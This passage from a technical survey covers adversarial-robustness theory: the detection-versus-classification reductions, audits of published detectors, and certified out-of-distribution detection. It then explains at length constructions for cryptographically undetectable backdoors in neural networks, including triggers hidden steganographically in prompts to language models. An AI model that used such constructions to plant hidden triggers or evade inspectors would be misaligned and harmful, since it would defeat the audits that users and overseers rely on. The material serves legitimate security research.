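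The codewords correspond to unaltered inputs and the flips to the attacker's changes. A receiver who accepts only 000 and 111 is a detector robust at ε = 2. The search in Theorem 4 checks the strings one flip away from 001, which are 000, 011 and 101, and the detector accepts only 000.

### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 proves the converse, that a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose ordinary risk and robust risk with detection at ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on the input *x̂* and searches for another input within ε/2 of *x̂* that the classifier labels differently. If one exists, the detector rejects *x̂*; otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label.

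To see why this works, take an input *x* on which the classifier is robust, so that it gives the correct label *y* to everything within ε/2 of *x*. The detector then accepts *x* and labels it *y*. Suppose it also accepted some *x̂* within ε of *x* and gave it a wrong label. The classifier would then have to give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of *x̂*. But the point halfway between *x* and *x̂* is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to give it two different labels, which is impossible.

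Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between the two inputs. Suppose inputs are single bits, 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and distance is the number of flips. An accurate classifier is automatically robust at distance 1/2, because the attacker cannot make half a flip. But no detector is robust at distance 1, because it has to accept both bits and one flip turns a cat into a dog. The usual distances between images do have midpoints, apart from rounding.

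Unlike Theorem 4, the converse also reduces ordinary accuracy. The new detector accepts an unaltered input with the right label only if the classifier is robust on it, so the detector's ordinary accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 94% ordinary accuracy and 74% robust accuracy would yield a detector that labels only 74% of unaltered inputs correctly and rejects at least 20% of them.

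### What "nearly" leaves out

The search in Theorem 4 may be impossible in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9<sup>3,072</sup>, or about 10<sup>2,931</sup>, candidate images. Following the detector's gradients may lead to an accepted input quickly, but this isn't guaranteed for a deep network.

Error-correcting codes have a similar gap between detection and correction. In a linear code, a receiver can detect errors by checking parity conditions, which takes one matrix multiplication. Correcting them means finding the nearest codeword, which is NP-hard in general, and some cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that it is hard for random linear codes. If the inputs of a classification task are codewords of such a code and each label is one bit of the original message, detecting flipped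 bits is easy. Under the same assumption, however, no efficient classifier can withstand even half as many flips as the detector can. The task is artificial, but it shows that ignoring computing time can hide a large difference between detection and classification.

The construction does preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no further data. Limits on robust classification that hold regardless of computing power therefore apply to detection too, at twice the distance. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that for certain tasks every classifier with high ordinary accuracy has a robust risk of at least some β at ε. By Theorem 4, every detector with the same ordinary accuracy has a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem yields 2ε.) Results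 on how much extra data is needed for robustness carry over in the same way.

Computational hardness results for robust classification do not imply that detection is hard. Bubeck and colleagues, and later Garg and colleagues, constructed distributions for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions. An efficient detector for such a distribution would imply only an inefficient classifier, which these results allow.

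### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. He imagines two defences for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Defence A is an ordinary classifier that is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. When he wrote, the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have doubted the claim for A immediately. There was no comparable result for B, and its claim might have seemed more modest. But Theorem 4 shows that B could be turned into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, which matches the claim for A except in computing time.

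The sceptic's inference also assumes that extra computing time would not make such a classifier much easier to build. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true. In support, he cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification of certain synthetic data requires more examples however much computation is available. He also notes that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. If the assumption holds, a claim like B's may still be true, but it deserves the scrutiny that a breakthrough in classification would receive.

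He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − ordinary error − false-alarm rate − miss rate.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a 5% ordinary error, a 20% false-alarm rate and a 19% miss rate against ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes of up to 4. By the bound, these rates imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, whereas the best classifier at that distance reached 10%. On handwritten digits, the same detector's evaluation allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

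For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published numbers implied a classifier better than any then known. A detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% robust accuracy where the best classifier had 30%, but three of the twelve implied an improvement of less than ten percentage points. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector. Later attacks that did adapt broke many of these detectors.

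Certified defences are a useful comparison because their accuracies are proved, so a weak attack cannot inflate them. A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that its label stays the same everywhere within some distance of an input. Tramèr compared one with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues:

| Detector's distance | Certified accuracy with rejection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the distance |
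|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The numbers match the factor of two closely, but there are only two pairs. Tramèr also warns that the theorem is less informative here, because an inefficient classifier with a better certificate would not be surprising. Unlimited computation would certainly help to certify a classifier, since one could check every point within the distance.

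### Whether the verdict would change now

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their robust accuracy at 8/255, measured under a standard set of attacks, or under other attacks if those have produced a lower figure. As of April 2026, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. In the 2021 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues that supplied the audit's CIFAR-10 baseline, the best model trained without external data has a robust accuracy of 64.58%, so the record has risen by about nine percentage points.

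Moving the radius outward can only lower a model's robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also limits what its models can achieve at other distances. The audit's four ℓ<sub>∞</sub> claims for CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

| Detector's distance | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance, in the audit | Best listed classifier at half the distance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
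| 4/255 | 96% | 85% | at most 95.23% |
| 8/255 | 66% | 79% | at least 73.71% |
| 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 73.71% |
| 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 73.71% |

The first, third and fourth claims still imply a classifier better than any on the list, and the second still does not. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the audit's ℓ<sub>2</sub> claims, or those for other datasets, still imply a better classifier than any that exists, and classifiers may have improved enough to close some of the smaller gaps. It also has no figure at 4/255, the distance in the imagined example. If the best accuracy at that distance has risen by the same nine points, it is now about 88%, and a claim of 90% would no longer be so surprising.

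*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) has since reported a higher figure, 76.4% at 8/255, after replacing the final stage of the leading model. This is still below 80%, so it would not change the table's verdicts. The new stage switches abruptly between choices, which disrupts gradient-based attacks. Testing it therefore required new attacks, and stronger ones could lower the figure. That has happened to another modification of the same model, which RobustBench lists at 75.28% under the standard attacks but 73.10% under attacks adapted to it.

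In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model using 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as external data. The gain therefore came from extra computation without new photographs. This somewhat weakens the premise that computation cannot substitute for data, but the computation went into training, while the classifier in Theorem 4 uses its extra computation only after training, on each new input.

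They also estimate how far robust accuracy could rise. Curves fitted to many training runs level off near 90% for perturbations of up to 8/255, even with unlimited data. To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If they had labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in their label, and some clearly showed something else.

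If 90% is the limit for classifiers at 8/255, then by Theorem 4 it is also the limit for detectors at 16/255. This would hold even though a detector may reject an image that has become ambiguous. However, the 90% figure comes from extrapolation and a very small human study, so it is much less certain than the theorem.

### Unfamiliar inputs and certified detection

Tramèr's theorems concern bounded changes to in-distribution inputs. They do not apply when a clothing classifier is shown a photograph of a house number, because the photograph is not a slightly changed image of clothing. A detector could have zero robust risk with detection and still accept every out-of-distribution input, because that risk is measured only on in-distribution inputs and bounded changes to them.

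The theorems also don't cover adversarial patches, in which an attacker replaces one small connected area of an image. The number of pixels in such a patch is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Changing a patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner produces an image that no single patch of twice the size could produce.

An attacker can also start from an OOD input and alter it slightly so that a detector accepts it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein address this in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their method, GOOD, flags inputs on which a classifier has low confidence, and computes an upper bound on the classifier's confidence for all inputs within ε of a given OOD input. If this bound is below the threshold for flagging, no change within ε can make the detector accept the input.

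GOOD obtains the limit by interval bound propagation, which replaces each value in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, and the attacker can move *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the final confidence. The ranges can be much too wide because the method treats related values as independent. If two neurons both output *a* and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. A detector may therefore be robust around an input even when the method cannot prove it.

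The certificate holds for one OOD input at a time. It does not cover an OOD input on which the network is already confident, so it does not conflict with the impossibility theorems for unseen distributions. The researchers train the network with a collection of OOD images and report that, in experiments, the certificates also hold for inputs from the other OOD collections they tested.

GOOD loses almost no ID accuracy on CIFAR-10, while robust classifiers lose a lot, because its guarantee covers only changes to OOD inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, states that it deliberately leaves out altered ID inputs to avoid harming ID performance. Its method, ProoD, also guarantees that the network does not become ever more confident as inputs move far from the training data, as networks built from the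 common ReLU neurons are known to do.

The one-sided requirement is easier to meet because it needs only half the separation between ID and OOD inputs. A detector that flags everything within ε of each OOD input and accepts every unaltered ID input can exist only if all ID inputs are more than ε from all OOD inputs. If it must also accept everything within ε of each ID input, the distance must be more than 2ε, since otherwise the point halfway between an ID and an OOD input would have to be both flagged and accepted. The same factor of two appears in Tramèr's theorems.

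*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified defences cannot compete with adversarially trained models at 8/255, because they are trained for provable bounds as well as good performance. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) instead uses randomised smoothing. Smoothing runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers, so that a small change to the input can alter the combined answer only slightly. A second network removes most of the noise from each copy before it reaches the model. This method can produce certificates for standard OOD detectors that were not trained for certification.

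### Efficient detection and mitigation

Tramèr left open whether an efficient reduction between detection and classification exists, but thought it implausible that his approach would give one. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove an efficient equivalence between a different pair of tasks, defence by detection and defence by mitigation. A trainer publishes a model *f*, and an attacker with limited computing time sends it a batch of any inputs, with no bound on distance. A defence by detection must raise an alarm whenever *f* makes too many errors on the batch. A defence by mitigation supplies its own answers, and must either get most of them right or raise an alarm. Neither defence may raise an alarm often on ID inputs.

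For classification, a detector can be converted into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns *f*'s answers along with its alarm. A mitigator becomes a detector if it keeps its own alarm and also raises one when its answers differ from *f*'s on many inputs. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label, so the two answers must differ wherever the mitigator is right and *f* is wrong. Neither conversion needs a search, so the time and the number of examples stay about the same.

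The efficient equivalence lets the mitigator raise an alarm instead of answering, whereas the classifier in Theorem 4 must label every input. It is therefore not an efficient version of Theorem 4, and it leaves Tramèr's question open.

The equivalence fails for tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level *k* is an input about √*k* levels higher. A model trained on *K* examples can answer inputs only up to roughly level *K*. An attacker who repeatedly feeds the model its own answers reaches an input too hard for the model after about √*K* rounds.

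Encryption hides the level of some inputs, so a detector cannot tell a hard one from an ordinary one. A mitigator doesn't need to know the level, because with about √*K* fresh examples it can compute a valid answer without decrypting the input. If *K* is 10,000, that is on the order of a hundred extra examples, while a detector fails even with a number of examples polynomial in *K*. The task is artificial, and the result shows only that detection is sometimes harder than giving a correct answer.

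## Backdoors hidden by cryptography: the 2022 constructions

Encryption hides which inputs are difficult in Gluch and Goldwasser's task, but cryptography can also hide a change to the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally define undetectable backdoors and prove that they exist under standard assumptions. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

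### The trainer and the inspector

An honest training algorithm, Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier *h*. A backdoor adds two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input *x* into a trigger *x′* within a fixed distance γ of *x*. The classifier *h̃* gives *x* and *x′* opposite labels.

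An inspector receives a classifier and must decide whether Train or Backdoor produced it. The inspector may know both algorithms but not the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, every polynomial-time inspector has only a negligible advantage over random guessing. Running times and advantages depend on a security parameter *n*, such as the length of the key in bits.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those with white-box access. The paper also defines a weaker version for inspectors who see only summary statistics, such as the average loss.

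An undetectable backdoor must leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged, because measuring accuracy on fresh examples would otherwise reveal it. If honest classifiers are accurate, triggers must therefore be very rare in ordinary data. Undetectability is always relative to a particular training algorithm, Train, so a model can be indistinguishable from those one algorithm produces and clearly different from those another produces.

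### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check it. The scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a new valid pair of message and signature with more than negligible probability, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

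Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof divides each input into some content *w*, a single bit *y* and a block σ of *n* bits. The altered classifier is

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = the label that *y* encodes, if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activating the backdoor changes only *y* and σ, so it alters at most *n* + 1 bits. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 24,576 bits, and a 512-bit signature would take up about 2% of them. If the altered bits are the lowest bits of separate pixel values, no value changes by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale. An input with fewer than *n* + 1 bits is too short to hold both *y* and σ.

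To see why an inspector cannot detect this backdoor by sending queries, suppose one could, with an advantage of 1%. The two classifiers give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. The inspector must therefore send *h̃* a validly signed input at least 1% of the time, since its view would otherwise be the same in both cases. A forger who has only the verification key could then proceed as follows:

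1. Train *h* honestly and combine it with the verification key to obtain *h̃*, which requires no secret.
2. Run the inspector on *h̃* and answer its queries.
3. Check each query with the verification key, and output the first one that carries a valid signature.

This forger would succeed at least 1% of the time, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. The same argument rules out any non-negligible advantage.

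The code of *h̃* contains the verification key but not the signing key, so even an inspector who reads every weight cannot efficiently find an input on which *h* and *h̃* differ. However, the inspector may recognise the signature check and conclude that someone altered the model, so the construction is not white-box undetectable.

A neural network can check the signature in a fixed number of layers. For one signature scheme, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a four-layer check that runs alongside the original network. They suggest that it would look more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose verification circuit would, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss it.

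### Why seeing triggers does not help to make new ones

A fixed password of *n* bits would hide the backdoor from a black-box inspector equally well, since each guess would have only a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of being right. But anyone who read the weights could find the password, and anyone who saw enough triggers could work it out. The signature construction prevents both, so a customer who buys one altered loan application from the company, for example, cannot use it to alter a friend's.

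Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two observers. Both have the full description of *h̃*. One of them can also submit inputs of its choice and receive the corresponding triggers. Each observer tries to produce two inputs that are close together but receive different labels, without reusing a trigger it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer with access to triggers, some efficient observer without them succeeds almost equally often. (The formal definition forbids reuse only for the second input of the pair. An observer could then submit a trigger and its original in reverse order, so the rule has to cover both inputs.)

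The definition compares observers because *h* may have adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, which anyone might find. Finding one would violate a requirement that nobody can produce new adversarial examples.

The proof again relies on the security of signatures. A validly signed input in the first observer's new pair would be a forgery, so except with negligible probability, neither input has a valid signature and *h* itself gives them different labels. The second observer can find such a pair without help. It replaces the verification key in *h̃* with one from a key pair it generated itself, then runs the first observer's procedure, using its own signing key to supply the triggers. Any pair of unsigned inputs this produces also works on the original model.

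Even if *h* has no adversarial examples, every input to *h̃* has a trigger nearby, but nobody without the key can find one, no matter how many other triggers they have seen.

### Hiding a secret direction in random weights

To deceive a white-box inspector, the malicious trainer needs altered weights that look like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues choose an algorithm whose honest weights have a known distribution. The algorithm, random Fourier features, comes from work by Rahimi and Recht in 2007 and produces a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the honest trainer draws a vector *g* of *d* independent standard normal numbers and a phase *b* between 0 and 1. On input *x*, the unit computes

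cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)),

where ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The trainer never adjusts these hidden weights. It only fits the output weights to the data, and the sign of the weighted sum of the units gives the label.

The malicious trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the vectors *g* from a distribution that makes ⟨*g*, *s*⟩, for a secret vector *s*, extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5, for every unit. Adding *s* to an input *x* activates the backdoor. If ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* is 0.1, the unit's output is cos(0.2π), about 0.81. If ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is 3.5, adding *s* raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes about −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum of the outputs does too, whatever output weights the trainer has fitted. The proof assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero,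 because the small errors in the half-integers could otherwise affect the result.

The altered vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to *s*, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". If *d* is 100 and *s* has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. This spacing is so small that the mean and variance along *s* match those of honest weights to thousands of decimal places. Someone who knows *s* can still recognise the altered weights at once, because every product ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ has a fractional part near 0.5, while honest weights give evenly spread fractional parts. But with a guess at *s* that is wrong by only 2 degrees, the altered weights also give almost evenly spread fractional parts, so someone searching for *s* gets little indication that a guess is close.

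The difficulty of finding *s* comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), in which an algorithm must distinguish two kinds of pairs (*y*, *z*). In both, *y* is a vector of standard normal numbers. In one, *z* is uniform between 0 and 1. In the other, *z* is the fractional part of γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ plus a small error, where *u* is a secret direction and γ here is a scale of at least 2√*d*. Keeping only the vectors *y* whose *z* is close to 0.5 gives the layered distribution.

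Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers often relies on such lattice problems being hard.

A short reduction then proves that the backdoor is undetectable. Suppose an efficient inspector could distinguish the two kinds of network. Given a set of vectors of unknown origin, anyone could use them as hidden weights, run the rest of the training algorithm and give the resulting network to the inspector. Honest vectors would produce an honest network and layered vectors a backdoored one, so the inspector's answer would show which kind they were and thereby solve the underlying lattice problem.

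The limit is computational, since an inspector with unlimited time could distinguish the two distributions from a polynomial number of samples by searching through all directions. Goldwasser and colleagues also explain that spectral methods, which look for directions of unusual variance, do not find the backdoor because they would have to detect layers that have almost no effect on the variance.

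The backdoor stays hidden even if the inspector sees the training data as well as the weights. The trainer can also prove that it ran the prescribed algorithm on the client's data, because it has tampered only with the random numbers. The client could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers, by requiring proof that the trainer sampled them correctly, or by having several servers generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. These measures suit a client who knows which algorithm to run and only rents computing power. They are harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise.

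Unlike the signature construction, this backdoor is easy to replicate. Anyone who sees an input and its trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain *s*, then add *s* to any other input.

The paper makes the trigger smaller by giving *s* only *d*<sup>1/*c*</sup> non-zero entries, where the trainer chooses the constant *c*. The length of *s* is then 2*d*<sup>1/(2*c*)</sup>. With 10,000 inputs and *c* = 2, the trigger changes 100 of them and has length 20. With *c* = 4, it changes 10 and has length about 6.3, but the security proof then relies on the hardness of a problem in about 10 dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. The theorem still allows any constant *c* because it concerns what happens as *d* grows without limit.

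### Random ReLU networks

The second white-box construction uses a hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The honest trainer again draws each hidden weight vector from a standard normal distribution. The classifier averages the outputs of its *m* units and compares the average with a threshold that the trainer sets from the data.

The malicious trainer changes the variance in one secret direction from 1 to 1 + θ. This direction is a unit vector ν with only *k* non-zero entries. Adding λν to an input, where λ is larger than 1/θ, activates the backdoor. The values entering the units then vary more widely, and because the units set negative values to zero, their average output rises above the threshold. The backdoor can therefore turn negative labels into positive ones but not the reverse.

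An inspector looking for ν faces the problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which seeks a direction with few non-zero entries along which the data vary unusually. Suppose the network has a million inputs and a million hidden units, *k* is 1,000 and θ is 0.5. The true variance along ν is then 1.5, but in a sample of this size, chance alone produces a variance of about 4 in the most variable direction, so ordinary PCA does not single out ν. Checking only directions with 1,000 non-zero entries would work in principle, but there are about 10<sup>3432</sup> ways to choose which entries are non-zero.

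Goldwasser and colleagues base this result on the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on *N* nodes, each pair is linked with probability one half. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish such a graph from one with links added between all pairs in a hidden group of far fewer than √*N* nodes. The reduction from networks to weights is the same as before.

The extra variance along ν must be small to stay hidden. If ν had only 50 non-zero entries in the example above, the weights on those 50 inputs would have a variance of 1.01. This is seven standard errors above 1, so an inspector could find them by checking one input at a time. The paper allows any bounded θ when *k* is below √*d*, but this test shows that θ must also shrink when *k* is much smaller than √*d*.

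Even a faint direction does not meet the strict definition of undetectability. With *k* = 1,000, the sum of the squared weights is slightly larger in the altered network, and a test of that sum alone has an advantage of about 0.14. That is far from negligible, although the test is too weak to identify an altered network reliably. The planted clique conjecture does not rule out such tests, because it concerns only reliable ones.

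The network is also so simple that an outsider hardly needs the key. Honest inputs have length 1 and give an average of about 0.40, so a useful threshold must be close to that. Adding 3ν to an input perpendicular to ν raises the average to about 1.52, but adding 3 to any single zero entry also raises it far above the threshold, to about 1.26. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction to show that their approach is general, and say they did not try to optimise it.

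### Robust models and their backdoored twins

Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always returned classifiers with no adversarial examples within distance γ, but had a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers within that distance. If an efficient certifier approved 90% of the honest classifiers, it would also have to approve almost exactly 90% of the backdoored ones, or it could be used to detect the backdoor. But any input to a backdoored classifier can be changed by at most γ to trigger the backdoor, so these classifiers aren't robust. An efficient certifier that never approves them must therefore also reject nearly all the honest classifiers, even though those are robust within γ.

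The argument also works in reverse. The labels of certified classifiers, described in the previous section, provably stay the same within some distance of an input. No sound method can prove this for a classifier with a trigger inside that distance. If an efficient method regularly succeeds on classifiers produced by an honest training algorithm, it can distinguish them from backdoored ones, so that algorithm has no white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers within that distance.

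Goldwasser and colleagues note that their construction for random Fourier features works even if the trainer fits the output weights with a method for certifiably robust linear classifiers. This is consistent with the reversed argument, because the certificate covers only small changes to the features, and the trigger reverses every feature with a small change to the input.

The signature construction works with every training algorithm against certifiers that can only query the classifier. It also works against inspectors who can read the weights but judge robustness by attacking the model, because no efficient attack can find a validly signed input. An image classifier with a measured robust accuracy of 74% at 8/255 could have a trigger within 1/255 of every image, and the attacks would not reveal it. The inspector would have to examine the network's structure instead.

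### What the key adds, and what the trainer must control

A backdoor key gives its holder extra power only if outsiders cannot achieve the same effect without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this power as backdoor strength, which compares the adversarial examples the key produces with the best that an efficient outsider can find in the same model. A strength above 1 means the key holder does better. They report that the CLWE construction has a strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An efficient outsider can therefore do at least as well without knowing *s*.

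The size of the trigger makes this plausible. With honest weights, the correlation between a unit's outputs at two inputs a distance *r* apart is exp(−2π<sup>2</sup>*r*<sup>2</sup>), which is already below 1% at *r* = 0.5. A change of that length in almost any direction gives the output layer nearly unrelated features and may well change the label. The secret vector is longer still, with a length of at least 2. Goldwasser and colleagues had compared their triggers with natural adversarial examples at a distance of about √*d*. That distance is an upper bound, from a general result that most inputs lie within about √*d* of a classifier's decision boundary, so a particular classifier can have much closer adversarial examples.

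Christ and Gunn's observation weakens the construction's implications for certification. An outsider's search for adversarial examples is an efficient test, so it must succeed about as often on honest networks as on backdoored ones. The honest networks are therefore not robust at the trigger's distance, and this construction does not provide a robust model with a backdoored version that is indistinguishable from it. The backdoor is still undetectable, and the key holder still doesn't need to search, because the same *s* works for every input.

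The constructions also require control over more than the training labels. In the signature construction the trainer changes the model directly, and in the other two the trainer chooses the random hidden weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker whose secret can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger condition that is computationally hard to learn, because the training procedure would itself have learned it.

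Both white-box constructions work only for networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves unchanged. In most neural networks, training adjusts every layer, so the final weights have no simple known distribution that a backdoored network's weights could match. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive such training, and whether one backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Later work extends white-box undetectability to deeper networks, under different assumptions about what an honest model looks like.

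## Undetectable backdoors in deeper and pre-trained networks

Someone inspecting the weights of a network with a signature-based backdoor may recognise the signature check. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) hide the check by obfuscating the whole network. This extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and to any training method, provided the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished model before release.

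### From black-box to white-box undetectability

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its code is hard to understand. Ideally, nobody could learn more from the new code than from the program's inputs and outputs. White-box access would then reveal no more than black-box access, so a backdoor hidden from black-box inspectors would also be hidden from inspectors who can read the code.

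Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a more limited guarantee. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time test can distinguish their obfuscated versions with more than negligible advantage. For example, such a test could not reliably tell whether the original program computed *x* + *x* or 2*x*.

This guarantee does not apply directly to a backdoored model and its honest original, because they give different outputs on triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues bridge the gap with a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator expands 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings. The argument compares three programs:

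1. The honest program contains no check.
2. The second program contains a truly random string *r* and behaves differently if its input includes a seed that the generator expands into *r*. The generator can produce at most 2<sup>128</sup> of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible strings, so there is almost certainly no such seed. The program then computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
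3. The third program is the same except that *r* is the generator's output on a secret seed. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish it from the second program could also distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones.

The third program has a working backdoor, but no efficient inspector can therefore tell it from the honest one, even with the full code.

To make the backdoor non-replicable, Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature of the rest of the input, as in the 2022 signature construction. (They state that obfuscation is essential here because it hides the signing key, but their program contains only the verification key.)

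The trainer converts the neural network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The circuit rounds each input value to *k* bits. If the network's output changes at most *L* times as fast as its input, this rounding changes the output by at most *L*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 0.0001 for *L* = 100 and *k* = 20. The trigger occupies only the lowest bits, so with enough precision the triggered input can be as close to the original as the trainer wants.

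Text has no such low-order bits, so for language models the theorem assumes a steganographic function, which can hide a string of bits in a prompt and later recover it. For example, the paper suggests encoding each bit by spelling a word correctly or with a common typo, so a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 words. A prompt that hides the right seed makes the model behave like a second, malicious language model. This version omits the signature, and the paper leaves open what non-replicability should mean for text.

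### The objection to obfuscated honest models

The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate honest models, since published weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. But Bogdanov and colleagues object that honest models containing obfuscated circuits are contrived. The theorem does not apply to a customer who accepts only unobfuscated networks.

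Obfuscation is also too slow to use. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions. It runs in polynomial time, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting backdoors as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough.

### Collisions in networks that compress their inputs

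Bogdanov and colleagues do without obfuscation, and their backdoors stay hidden from inspectors with unlimited time. The key does not let its holder change a label with a small change to the input. Instead, it produces collisions, which are pairs of distant inputs that the model maps to nearly equal outputs. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three requirements:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input values by a matrix *A* with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries of *A* are independent standard normal numbers, and training leaves them unchanged.
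- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two outputs is at least *a* times and at most *b* times the distance between the corresponding first-layer outputs, for some positive numbers *a* and *b*. The ratio *D* = *b*/*a* is the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind approximately preserve the distances between data points, so they are a natural way to shorten inputs. Researchers also sometimes limit how much layers can stretch distances to make networks more robust. However, no layer after the first may compress its input, because compression would map some distinct points to the same output. The theorem therefore does not cover a classifier that narrows to ten outputs if *m* is 100. It suits networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent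 inputs so that other software can compare them.

The backdoor key is a vector *z* with entries of 1 and −1 that *A* maps almost to zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, the inputs *x* and *x* + *z* give nearly the same first-layer output, and the later layers can enlarge the difference by at most a factor of *b*.

Suppose *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100. If we ignore constants and logarithms, here and below, a random vector of 1s and −1s moves the first layer's output by about 1,000, while *z* moves it by about 1,000/2<sup>100</sup>, or 8 × 10<sup>−28</sup>.

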